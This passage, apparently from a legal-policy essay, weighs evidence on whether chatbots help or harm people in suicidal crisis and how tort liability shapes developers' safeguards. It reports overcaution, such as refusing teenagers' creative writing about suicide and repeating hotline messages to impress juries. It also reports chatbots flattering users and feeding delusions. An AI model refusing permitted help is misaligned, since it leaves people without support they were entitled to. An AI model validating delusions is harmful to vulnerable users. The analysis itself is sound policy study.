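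It would also be hard to say which chatbot was best. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.5 led overall and on drug misuse, Claude Fable 5 led on domestic violence, and GPT-5.2, an older model, led on suicide and self-harm. If the law required every company to match the leader, all but one would be negligent on each subject, and the leader on suicide would be negligent on domestic violence. Rivals' performance is more useful as evidence against a company that claims a safeguard was impossible. In Nadia's case, if several competing chatbots had asked her the question, the company could hardly say that no chatbot could have been expected to ask it.

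## Are people in crisis better or worse off for talking to chatbots?

If the chatbot had asked Nadia about suicide on Friday night, it would have passed the engineer's test, but she might still have attempted suicide on Sunday. Ratings of a chatbot's replies don't measure what happens to people afterwards, and the choice of a legal standard depends partly on that. A rule strict enough to end such conversations could lead to more deaths if talking to a chatbot usually helps people in crisis, or prevent deaths if it usually makes things worse.

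### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a chatbot or a control group. Many measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. To compare trials that used different surveys, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, the resulting effect size is small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

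*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies instead of following a script, Dartmouth College's Therabot. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial nearly five times as large of Kai, which people message through WhatsApp or iMessage. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy chatbot ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed users of the chatbot Ash without a control group.

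| Chatbot | Participants and length | Control group | Effect on depression | People at risk of suicide | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder; 4 weeks | Waiting list | Fell 6.1 points, against 2.6 on the waiting list | Some disclosed suicidal thoughts | Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it |
| Kai | 995 distressed Israeli students; 12 weeks | Group therapy, or waiting list | Fell 2.0 points relative to the waiting list (about 0.4) | Excluded if acutely suicidal | Clinicians reviewed flagged conversations |
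| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147 English-speaking adults, not selected for symptoms; 3 weeks | No chatbot | 0.47 for ChatMind, 0.44 for ChatGPT | No specific exclusion, but nobody in psychiatric treatment | No live reviewers; ChatMind directed people to helplines automatically |
| Ash | 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms; 10 weeks | None | 0.93, comparing people with themselves | Excluded if they had active suicidal thoughts | Automated safeguards, which clinicians checked |

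The Therabot result is impressive for four weeks' use, and the effect on anxiety was also large, at 0.84. But people on the waiting list improved too. Ash's 0.93 includes any improvement its users would have made without it, so it can't be compared with the other figures. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the Therabot trial, notes that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were already receiving other treatment.

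In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people given the chatbot. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with staff monitoring its conversations, and it can't show how the same participants would have done without that monitoring.

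A second paper on what appears to be the same Kai trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the scores of 977 students. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among those who used Kai and rose by 1.2 points among those on the waiting list, so more than half of the gap came from the control group getting worse. The trial took place during a period of national stress, and keeping people steady through such a period is a real benefit. But anxiety rose just as much among students who attended weekly group therapy sessions of about 20 people. Since the group therapy didn't work, Kai's better result is weak evidence that it could replace a therapist.

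The team also registered the trial a month after starting to collect data, although registration is meant to fix the plan in advance. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

Pooled results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21, but it was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter calculation. The effect on anxiety was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and few reported much about safety. A review of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*,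 found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that new and expectant mothers who had access to a generative chatbot for a year were no less anxious or depressed as a result.

Chatbots probably help some people with mild or moderate depression a little, at least for a few weeks. We learn much less from the trials about people in crisis, because researchers tend to exclude them. Kai's trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic, in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Those criteria would have excluded Michael Lines during his manic episode. Researchers have good reasons for this, but the people they exclude are the most likely to appear in a lawsuit.

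Screening doesn't keep every crisis out of a study. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8% of participants in a pilot of another chatbot set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met their criteria for contacting the participant.

### Heavy use of general-purpose and companion chatbots

In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT reduced depression about as much as ChatMind did. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference, and ChatMind users completed fewer of their sessions. If the result holds up, though, state laws that restrict therapy chatbots but not ChatGPT rely on a distinction that makes little difference to users' symptoms. A still smaller trial suggests that tailoring a chatbot to give support does help. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents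 for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to standard GPT-4, to GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, or to a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell most in the group whose chatbot had the supportive instructions.

In the largest experiment on ordinary ChatGPT use, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers assigned only the kind of conversation and let participants choose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also can't show how participants would have done without ChatGPT, because everyone used it.

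*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. However, nearly two thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence. People whose friendships were already failing might also turn to a companion chatbot and later feel worse for reasons unrelated to it.

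The Kai trial found the opposite pattern. Its loneliest students wrote about twice as much to the chatbot as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. Students again chose how much to write, so those who felt better may have kept writing because it was helping. Kai also encouraged people to use what they had learned in their other relationships, which there is less reason to design a companion chatbot to do. Heavy use may therefore mean something different in each product, but a legal limit on hours would treat both products the same.

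### Accounts from people in crisis

Some people say a chatbot kept them alive. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Those accounts deserve to be taken seriously, since people usually know something about why a crisis ended. But suicidal crises often pass, and the students could not know what would have happened without Replika. People whom Replika had made worse were also less likely to still be using it when the survey went out, and anyone who had died could not respond.

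Clinicians' case reports have the opposite bias, because doctors write up patients who became ill. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors had the chat logs, which showed the chatbot reassuring her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking a stimulant and had gone without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered on medication but became ill again after she stopped taking it and slept badly. The chatbot plausibly strengthened her delusion, but the report can't show whether she would have become psychotic without it.

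It is easier to show that a chatbot caused harm when the harm is physical. MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences* describes a man who asked ChatGPT how to eat less salt, replaced it with a toxic substitute, and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors could look for the poison in his blood, but no blood test can show how much a conversation contributed to a delusion.

Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by feeding delusions. Some other notes described chatbots as helpful. The true number harmed is probably higher, because clinicians record chatbot use only if it comes up. A review in August 2026 sorted 119 papers into 22 kinds of mental health harm from chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the reviewers conceded that it was unclear how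 often even the best-known chatbot faults, such as flattery, occurred or how much they affected users.

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, can support both views. She told a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry several times that she wanted to die. According to MedCity News, it urged her to reach out to someone, but her parents found the conversations only after her death. Harry may have been the only outlet she could bear to use, or using it may have made it easier for her to tell nobody else.

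### What people would have instead

The value of a chatbot depends on what a person would do without it. For ongoing treatment in the United States, the alternative is often a wait. MedCity News reports that the average wait for a psychiatric appointment is 67 days in person and 43 days by video, and that more than 160 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health workers. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes a Therabot researcher who says there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. People who pay out of pocket commonly pay more than $100 a session.

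Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones. Most people who confide in a chatbot don't have a good therapist, so comparing the chatbot with one overstates the care they would otherwise get.

These figures describe routine care, and a person in immediate danger does not have to wait 67 days. In the United States, they can go to an emergency department or call or text 988, the national crisis line. By mid-2025 the line was answering roughly nine in ten calls, up from about seven in ten before the three-digit number began in 2022. It was handling about 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month, or about 140,000 a week.

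That capacity is small compared with the number of people who raise suicide with ChatGPT. If one in eight of the 1.2 million weekly users in OpenAI's 2025 estimate were American, and all those Americans contacted 988, the line's workload would roughly double. A law that requires chatbots to refer users to crisis lines therefore depends on governments to pay the staff who answer.

The best argument for letting a chatbot keep talking to someone in crisis is that many suicidal people would not call anyone. A 2023 analysis by David Hallford and colleagues, which pooled about 100 studies, found that only about 46% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told another person. A chatbot that ends the conversation may therefore be ending the only one the person is having. The argument is weaker for people who would have told a friend but told the chatbot instead.

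### Whether chatbots replace human help

Chatbots seem to affect whom people turn to. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may have felt better and no longer needed it, or they may have settled for less help than they needed. The researchers recorded what students intended, not what they did when things got worse.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on the MIT and OpenAI experiment, in which researchers gave some participants personal topics to discuss with ChatGPT. About 43% of those participants' conversations turned into emotional support. The support was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted preferences between AI and human help even among people who had not. A company that designs a general assistant to be warm may therefore change where users prefer to seek emotional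 support, even if they opened it for help with a spreadsheet.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 everyday conversations from 766 people who also filled in a depression survey. Those with at least moderate symptoms sought more support, often late at night, but ChatGPT did not direct them to professionals more often than the others. Some may already have had a therapist, and constant referrals can drive people away. But if the company wants its chatbot to lead people towards care, it should be referring people with these symptoms more often.

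Software can lead people to human help when its makers design it to. In England, 28 areas of the National Health Service let people refer themselves to talking therapy through a chatbot made by the company Limbic. Johanna Habicht and colleagues reported in 2024 that referrals rose by 15% in those areas, compared with 6% in similar areas without the chatbot. The increase was largest among people from minority groups. The areas chose to adopt the chatbot and may have differed from the comparison areas in other ways. The chatbot asked about symptoms and referred people to a clinic, but did not treat them. ChatGPT makes no such referral when it suggests that someone find a therapist.

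### What lawsuits and company figures leave out

A family can sue only after somebody has come to harm, and usually only if they find the conversations. A woman who talks to a chatbot until the urge to die has passed has no legal claim, and probably won't tell anyone it happened. So the public hears about deaths that chatbots may have caused, but almost nothing about deaths they may have prevented.

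Suppose again that a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, and that 1,400 of them would die by suicide in an average week if it did not exist. If the chatbot causes 20 deaths a week and prevents 100, it reduces the total to 1,320. If it causes 20 and prevents five, it raises the total to 1,415. The same 20 families could sue in either case, with the same transcripts, so a legislator could not tell which case is real even from thousands of lawsuits.

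The lawsuits can't show whether people would be safer if chatbots stopped talking about suicide, but that doesn't weaken any family's claim.

OpenAI's count of users in crisis doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their despair, relieved it or had no effect. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because users might be recovering or might have stopped mentioning suicide after learning that it brings up a hotline number.

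To learn whether its chatbot makes people in crisis better or worse off, OpenAI would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. Safer replies are worth having in the meantime, but the company's statistics on them cover only the chatbot's replies and don't show how users fare afterward.

### A study that could settle the question

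The ideal study would take people with suicidal thoughts, randomly give half of them a chatbot, and count suicide attempts and deaths in both groups. Because deaths are so rare, researchers would need about 3.5 million people in each group to detect a fall from 10 to 8 deaths per 100,000 people a year by the usual statistical standards.

Suicide attempts are more common among people already known to be at risk. In the veterans' study of safety planning, 5.29% of patients who received usual care showed suicidal behaviour. If a chatbot reduced that rate by a fifth, a trial could detect the reduction with about 6,300 patients in each group. That would be expensive, but hospitals have run larger trials of heart drugs.

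Such a trial could be ethical if nobody gave up any care to join it. Everyone would get the usual treatment, a safety plan and follow-up calls, and half would also get a chatbot with clinicians on hand. An independent board would review the results as they came in and stop the trial if either group did clearly worse. The researchers could not stop the control group from opening ChatGPT, so the trial would compare a supervised chatbot with whatever people use now. That comparison would be useful to a legislator deciding whether to allow supervised therapy chatbots.

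A clinical trial would not show how ChatGPT affects people nobody is monitoring, because researchers who saw a participant in danger would have to step in, as Therabot's staff did. Only the companies could come close to testing this, by randomly giving users one of two versions that clinicians considered acceptable. One version might offer to connect a suicidal user to a crisis counsellor within the chat, while the other showed the counsellor's number. Users could agree in advance, when they were well, to let researchers check their hospital and death records. Those who agreed would not be typical, but random assignment would still make the two groups similar.

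The daily time limits in Adam's Law may unintentionally give researchers another way to study this question. Once the limits take effect, researchers could compare Californians' emergency visits for self-harm just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays, and check whether the pattern differs from earlier years. Teenagers who lie about their age would make any effect harder to detect. The comparison would also measure only the effect of more time with a chatbot, which is a smaller change than gaining access to one.

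## How liability changes what developers do

Starting in July 2027, Adam's Law will require chatbots in California to stop talking to a child after two hours a day by default. Tort law instead gives companies a financial reason to prevent deaths they would expect to pay for, without specifying how. Economists call this deterrence. People who want to hold chatbots to a therapist's standard expect deterrence to make them safer, while opponents expect it to make companies stop their chatbots from talking to suicidal people.

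### Negligence, strict liability and vague rules

Judge Learned Hand, who decided the *T.J. Hooper* case, gave a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company that knows courts will apply this test saves money by taking every such precaution.

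Under strict liability, the company has the same reason to take those precautions, because each still saves more in damages than it costs. But it also pays for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which a careful company does not do under a negligence rule. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of an activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. If a quarry's income can't cover the damage its blasting does to nearby houses, the quarry should probably close. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that also prevents deaths, because nobody pays the company for preventing them.

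Both rules assume that the company knows what a court will decide. Unlike a driver who obeys a speed limit, a company told to use "reasonable care" may take every sensible precaution and still lose, so it has a reason to do more than the law requires or to leave the business. A vague standard can therefore deter more than a clear one. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that it can also deter less, because a company with very little idea what courts will require may skip a precaution and hope that a jury excuses it.

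### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from a million conversations with people in crisis. The conversations contribute to 10 deaths and prevent 15. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would reduce the 10 deaths to 5, and the conversations would still prevent 15. The firm pays $10 million for each death for which a court holds it liable.

| Rule | Yearly cost of staying | What the firm does | Deaths prevented minus deaths caused |
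|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | Stays without the safeguard | 5 |
| Clear negligence rule that requires the safeguard | $4 million | Stays with the safeguard | 10 |
| Vague negligence rule | $14 million | Withdraws | 0 |
| Strict liability | $54 million | Withdraws | 0 |

Under the clear negligence rule, skipping the safeguard would cost the firm $50 million for the five deaths it would have prevented, so the firm buys it and keeps $6 million. Under strict liability, the firm would pay $4 million for the safeguard and $50 million for the five deaths the safeguard would not prevent, so it leaves the market.

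Under the vague rule, courts find fault in one of the five remaining deaths, perhaps because an expert persuades a jury that a competent therapist would have done more. The firm expects to pay $14 million, so it leaves the market, although staying would save a net 10 lives. It would stay only if courts found fault in fewer than 12% of those deaths.

Having no liability looks better than two of the other rules only because the example assumes that the chatbot prevents 15 deaths. If it prevented three, it would cause two more deaths than it prevented even with the safeguard, and it would be better if the firm left the market. Nobody knows how many deaths a real chatbot prevents. The firm would make the same decision whether the number was 15 or three, because the deaths it prevents don't affect its profits.

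A therapist's standard is closest to the vague rule, since a jury decides after each death what competent care required. A statutory requirement such as a crisis referral is closest to the clear rule. Product liability falls between them, because many companies with reasonable designs would not be liable under the risk-utility test. None of the five views would make a company pay for every death. The dissenting judge in *Brown v. Shyne* came closest when he proposed that an unlicensed healer should pay for any injury his treatment caused.

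Under the vague rule, the firm could instead spend $2 million on measures that save nobody but impress juries, such as showing a hotline number after every message. Suppose these measures cut the share of deaths in which courts find fault from one in five to one in twenty. The firm would then expect to pay $8.5 million in total, and would stay in the market. If the repeated hotline messages drove some people away, so that the chatbot prevented 12 deaths instead of 15, the firm would lose nothing.

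### What the companies changed

Real companies have made many changes since families began to sue.

| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia sued the same day |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | Press reports of users' delusions; no suit yet from the Raines |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sued on 26 August; parents testified in the Senate on 16 September |
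| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI releases a default model with new crisis training | The same |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | More suits; a federal inquiry; California's SB 243, signed on 13 October |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages | More suits in November; SB 243 took effect on 1 January |
| 7 April 2026 | Google adds a one-touch crisis hotline to Gemini | Jonathan Gavalas's father sued in March |
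| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults name an emergency contact | California coordinated 12 suits in February |

There have been so many suits, hearings and bills that almost any change by a developer would have closely followed one of them. The timing of Character.AI's decision on minors is therefore weak evidence that legal pressure caused it, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought it suggested that "Lawyers have entered the chat."

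### Timing and cause

OpenAI published a long post on suicide safeguards the day the Raines sued. Its engineers can't have designed those plans in a day, although the company may have known the suit was coming. Some of the work had already begun three weeks earlier, when OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). By then the company had consulted more than 90 physicians and was building tools to detect distress. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependency.

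That earlier post did not mention suicide, parental controls or emergency contacts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the suit, mentioned all three. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it had begun work on family features earlier that year. That last claim may be true, but a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to make it. Most plausibly, the suit and the publicity made OpenAI speed up work that was partly under way and commit to a schedule.

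OpenAI's policy on calling the police also changed quickly. On 26 August the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September, the day Adam's father testified in the Senate, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Three weeks is a short time to rethink a privacy policy for purely clinical reasons. But the suit, the press coverage and the hearing all concerned Adam, so the dates can't show which of them mattered most.

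The lawsuit probably had less influence on the new crisis training. OpenAI dates the model's launch to 3 October, 38 days after the Raines sued, and more than 170 clinicians had contributed over several months. The company estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often afterwards.

Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, which it could hardly do without knowing which users were children. OpenAI took more than eight months to release the emergency-contact feature. It promised the feature for the second time in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which also discussed the coordinated suits and said the company would keep improving its technology "independent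 of any litigation".

Character.AI is stronger evidence that outside pressure caused a change. In August 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. In October he announced that minors could no longer chat freely on it. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* reports that the announcement cited news reports and regulators' questions but no internal safety research. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits either, though we can infer little from a defendant's silence about a suit.

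Garcia's lawsuit alone was probably not enough to make Character.AI ban minors from talking to its chatbots. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company made smaller changes the day Garcia sued. It announced further measures that December, after more families had sued. The ban came a year after Garcia's suit and five months after Judge Conway let most of it go ahead. Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* notes that the Federal Trade Commission was by then examining seven companies' chatbots. The day before Character.AI announced the ban, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

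Google's case is harder to interpret. About five weeks after the Gavalas suit, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced the one-touch hotline and $30 million for crisis lines. It also said that Gemini already had protections for minors. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* pointed out that Google did not mention the suit and that users could dismiss the hotline panel.

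Press coverage can also prompt changes without a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot. Meta announced new parental controls in October 2025, after Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines, which allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. None of the deaths described above involved Meta's chatbots, but the comparison is imperfect because Meta faced many suits over teenagers' use of its social networks. The eight state attorneys general whose suits Bernard and Hendrix describe sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after every change in the table, so those suits did not influence the changes.

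No court has yet held a chatbot's maker liable for a user's death, but the large companies have behaved much like the firm under the clear negligence rule, adding safeguards and staying in the market. One reason is their size. If OpenAI lost all 33 of the coordinated San Francisco cases and paid $10 million in each, it would owe $330 million, or about nine days of its reported 2025 revenue. Another is that OpenAI can't withdraw ChatGPT from crisis conversations the way a company can withdraw a therapy app. People will tell ChatGPT that they want to die whatever purpose OpenAI markets it for, so the company can only decide how it replies.

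### Companies that withdrew

Smaller companies have left the market. Yara AI, a therapy chatbot with a clinical psychologist among its founders, closed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood said that AI became dangerous when someone in crisis turned to it. According to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), Yara's users numbered in the low thousands and nothing alarming had happened to them. Braidwood named the Illinois ban among his reasons for closing, because investors wanted proof that the company would not "sleepwalk into liability". The law made Yara harder to rescue, but the company had already run out of money in July, before Illinois passed the law in August, and Braidwood's own doubts had made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor.

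Yara had raised less than $1 million, so a single $10 million verdict would have put it out of business. Liability therefore threatens small specialists most, even careful ones, while most people in crisis use products from companies that can afford to lose such a case. Braidwood said the last straw was OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Some of Yara's users presumably began doing so too.

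Woebot's closure is often mentioned in this context, but its founder blamed the FDA's requirements rather than lawsuits. Aguilar (2025) reports that the requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Woebot, available since 2017, followed scripts written by its staff, so it could hardly have improvised a dangerous reply.

Other companies changed how they described their products or where they offered them. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Earkick had stopped using words such as "counselor" to describe its chatbot. Earkick's users could still have the same conversations. The AP also reported that month that the makers of Ash had blocked users in Illinois.

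Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people who depend on it. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, asked California to warn parents that some teenagers might be at risk of suicide when Character.AI cut them off. The company limited teenagers' hours in stages and gave them lists of mental health resources. A family whose child died after the ban would have a difficult claim, because courts rarely require a company to keep offering a service. A company therefore has more legal reason to fear continuing to serve dependent users than cutting them off badly.

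### Insurance, safe harbours and damages caps

A therapist can buy malpractice insurance, often for a few hundred dollars a year, because insurers have decades of claims to study and one therapist's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Insurers don't have that history for chatbots, and one faulty update can affect millions of people in the same week, so an insurer could face thousands of claims at once.

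Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses. A clinic that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may decide not to use one, even under a psychologist's supervision.

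OpenAI bought insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to the Financial Times, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. The company also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

Insurance would not save the firm in the example. Under the vague rule it expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and an insurer that added 30% for its own costs and profit would charge $13 million. With the safeguard, the firm's total costs would be $17 million, compared with $14 million without insurance. But if the firm earned $20 million, insurance could be worth buying. Without it, the firm would make $6 million in an average year but lose money in about one year in four, when courts found it at fault in two or more deaths. With insurance, it would make a steady $3 million. The insurer could also refuse to cover firms without the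 safeguard, which would enforce the precaution without waiting for a verdict.

A safe harbour would do more. If the firm were immune from damages once it had bought the safeguard, it would pay the $4 million and stay in the market, as it does under the clear negligence rule. But the result depends on the condition for immunity. If the firm needed only a written policy that cost $500,000 and saved nobody, it would file the policy, skip the safeguard and contribute to 10 deaths a year instead of five. Utah's safe harbour carries that risk because the state does not have to approve the policy.

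A damages cap can be too low to make the firm buy the safeguard or too high for the firm to make a profit. Under the vague rule, a firm with the safeguard would pay for one death. Without it, the firm would also pay for the five deaths that the safeguard would have prevented. Buying the safeguard therefore makes sense only if five payments exceed $4 million, so the cap must be more than $800,000 per death. To make a profit, the firm must also spend less than $10 million on the safeguard and one payment combined, so the cap must be below $6 million.

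California's malpractice cap for a death was $650,000 in 2026 for each category of provider at fault. It limits only damages for losses such as grief and lost companionship, so a family can still recover lost income. But when a child dies, provable financial losses are often small. If the cap applied to chatbots and capped damages made up most of what the families could recover, the firm in the example would save money by skipping the safeguard.

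### Evidence from defensive medicine

Medicine is the nearest field in which researchers have spent many years studying how a vague standard affects behaviour. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that doctors often report practising "defensive medicine", which means providing or avoiding care mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. For most, this meant extra tests and referrals. But 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Doctors who want malpractice reform have a motive to exaggerate, and the state was in an insurance crisis at the time.

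Studies of what doctors actually do find smaller effects. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that limited malpractice liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but their relatives could. Active-duty patients received inpatient care that was about 5% less intensive, and their outcomes appeared no worse. Myungho Paik and colleagues found that after states capped damages, hospital spending did not fall and spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated in 2010 that defensive medicine cost about $46 billion a year, around 2% of American health spending.

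These findings suggest that fear of liability changes doctors' behaviour, though much less than doctors believe. They give little support to the hope that it makes patients safer. In 2020 Mello and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of malpractice risk and patient deaths outside obstetrics. Fifteen found no link, and five found limited evidence of one.

Liability could work better or worse for chatbots than it has for doctors. A hospital usually gets paid for an unnecessary scan, while an AI company earns nothing by being overcautious and may lose customers. Doctors also started from a high level of care after a century of professional training, so liability may achieve more in an industry where basic precautions were missing. The findings on avoidance are probably the most relevant, since a company can avoid a suicidal user more easily than a surgeon can avoid a patient in the emergency department.

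In a 2014 study, Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested this was because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe, because only a small share of killers are in therapy when they kill. A smaller increase is still plausible, and nobody has shown that these laws reduced homicides.

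### Hotline messages and refusals

Showing a crisis hotline number is the cheapest defensive measure a chatbot company can take, and it also helps in court. When Jonathan Gavalas's family sued Google, the company replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", and OpenAI made the same point about Adam Raine. If such counts impress juries, companies will want their chatbots to make more referrals, whether or not the repetition helps users.

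Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. A 16-year-old writing a story about her brother's suicide would therefore get no help from ChatGPT, and might conclude that the subject is shameful. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to a slower model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Belanger (2025) reports that users angry about the new restrictions demanded that the company treat them like adults.

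Altman made some concession to them in October 2025, when he announced that OpenAI would relax its restrictions for adults, saying it had mitigated the most serious mental health problems. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would not have done that seven weeks into the Raine case. Competition for users limits how defensive a general-purpose chatbot can become, which is another difference between OpenAI and the firm in the example. No company appears to publish how often its chatbot turns away people who wanted to talk, so we can't tell whether refusals have increased overall.

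### Records and monitoring

The Raines' complaint relies on the 377 messages that OpenAI's own software flagged. A company that kept no flags would have given their lawyers less evidence. Lior warned that a broad duty to act on danger could discourage companies from looking for it. By the same reasoning, it could also discourage them from keeping records.

So far, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring and alerts instead. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated systems that look for signs of serious danger. Trained staff then review the conversation, aiming to do so within an hour, before the company notifies the person the user has named. The message leaves out what the user wrote. Parents have received alerts since September 2025, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes their extension to eating disorders. The safety summaries introduced in May 2026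 also create a new record of earlier warning signs.

There are good reasons for this. Parents and legislators asked for alerts, and a company that had stopped monitoring after a child's death would have looked terrible. But each feature adds to OpenAI's legal exposure. If a reviewer reads a conversation and decides not to notify anyone, and the user dies that night, the family can show a jury which employee made that decision and when. OpenAI has also undertaken to provide a specific protection, so the lighthouse argument from *Indian Towing* applies. A rival without such a feature avoids that claim.

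Altman has said that OpenAI is developing ways to keep conversations private even from its own employees, with exceptions for threats to life and other critical risks. He also wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects what patients tell doctors. That protection might not keep transcripts out of suits like the Raines'. In California, a therapist can't use her patient's privilege to withhold relevant records when the family sues over the patient's death, and a privilege for chatbots would probably have the same exception. Short retention periods would shield a company more effectively. A company may generally delete old data on a regular schedule, but once it expects a lawsuit it must preserve the evidence, and a California jury may hold deliberate destruction against it.

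### Whether a later fix can count against the company

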